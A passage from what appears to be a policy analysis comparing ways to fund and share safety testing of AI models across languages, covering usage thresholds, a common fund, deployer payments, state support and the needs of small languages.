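| Usage threshold plus common fund | Mostly solved, since the fund pays below the threshold | Solved only if contributions follow spending | Fund pays for random checks |
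| Common fund plus deployers | Mostly solved, since blocking doesn't lower the contribution | Fund tests the original, deployers test retrained versions | Fund pays for random checks |
| Supported languages plus public results | Dropping a language becomes visible but still saves money | Not solved | Not solved |
| Mandatory tests plus state support | State can pay for small languages | State can test free models | Solved only if the tests go beyond official languages |
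| Developers' shared tests plus charities | No duty to escape | Anyone can run the published tests | Mostly not solved |

Combining a list of supported languages with public test results is the cheapest option to introduce, and developers would probably resist it least. It helps deployers choose a model, but it gives developers no reason to test in a language they can leave off the list.

A threshold and a fund work well together because they cover different languages. Each developer would pay for rating its own model in languages where it has many users and can see what they ask, such as Swahili or Bengali. The fund would pay for writing the shared tests, for the random checks, and for languages below the threshold. A large developer would then not have to pay for its rivals' ratings in the most widely used languages, which removes A's main complaint in the worked example. If deployers also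 paid, the arrangement would cover retrained models and services with special risks, such as medicine.

The smallest languages still need money reserved for them, or the fund's managers will be tempted to spend it where each test protects the most people. If the fund in the example set aside a tenth of its $3.7 million, it could pay for full tests of all five developers' models in only ten small languages a year. The same money would pay for a basic test of one widely used model in about 75 such languages a year. Even then, the fund might struggle to find raters in such small communities.

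State support can pay for what the fund leaves out, but governments tend to fund their own languages first. If the EU collected a levy from large developers and spent it only on EU languages, Swahili speakers would gain little, even though some of the developers' revenue comes from them.
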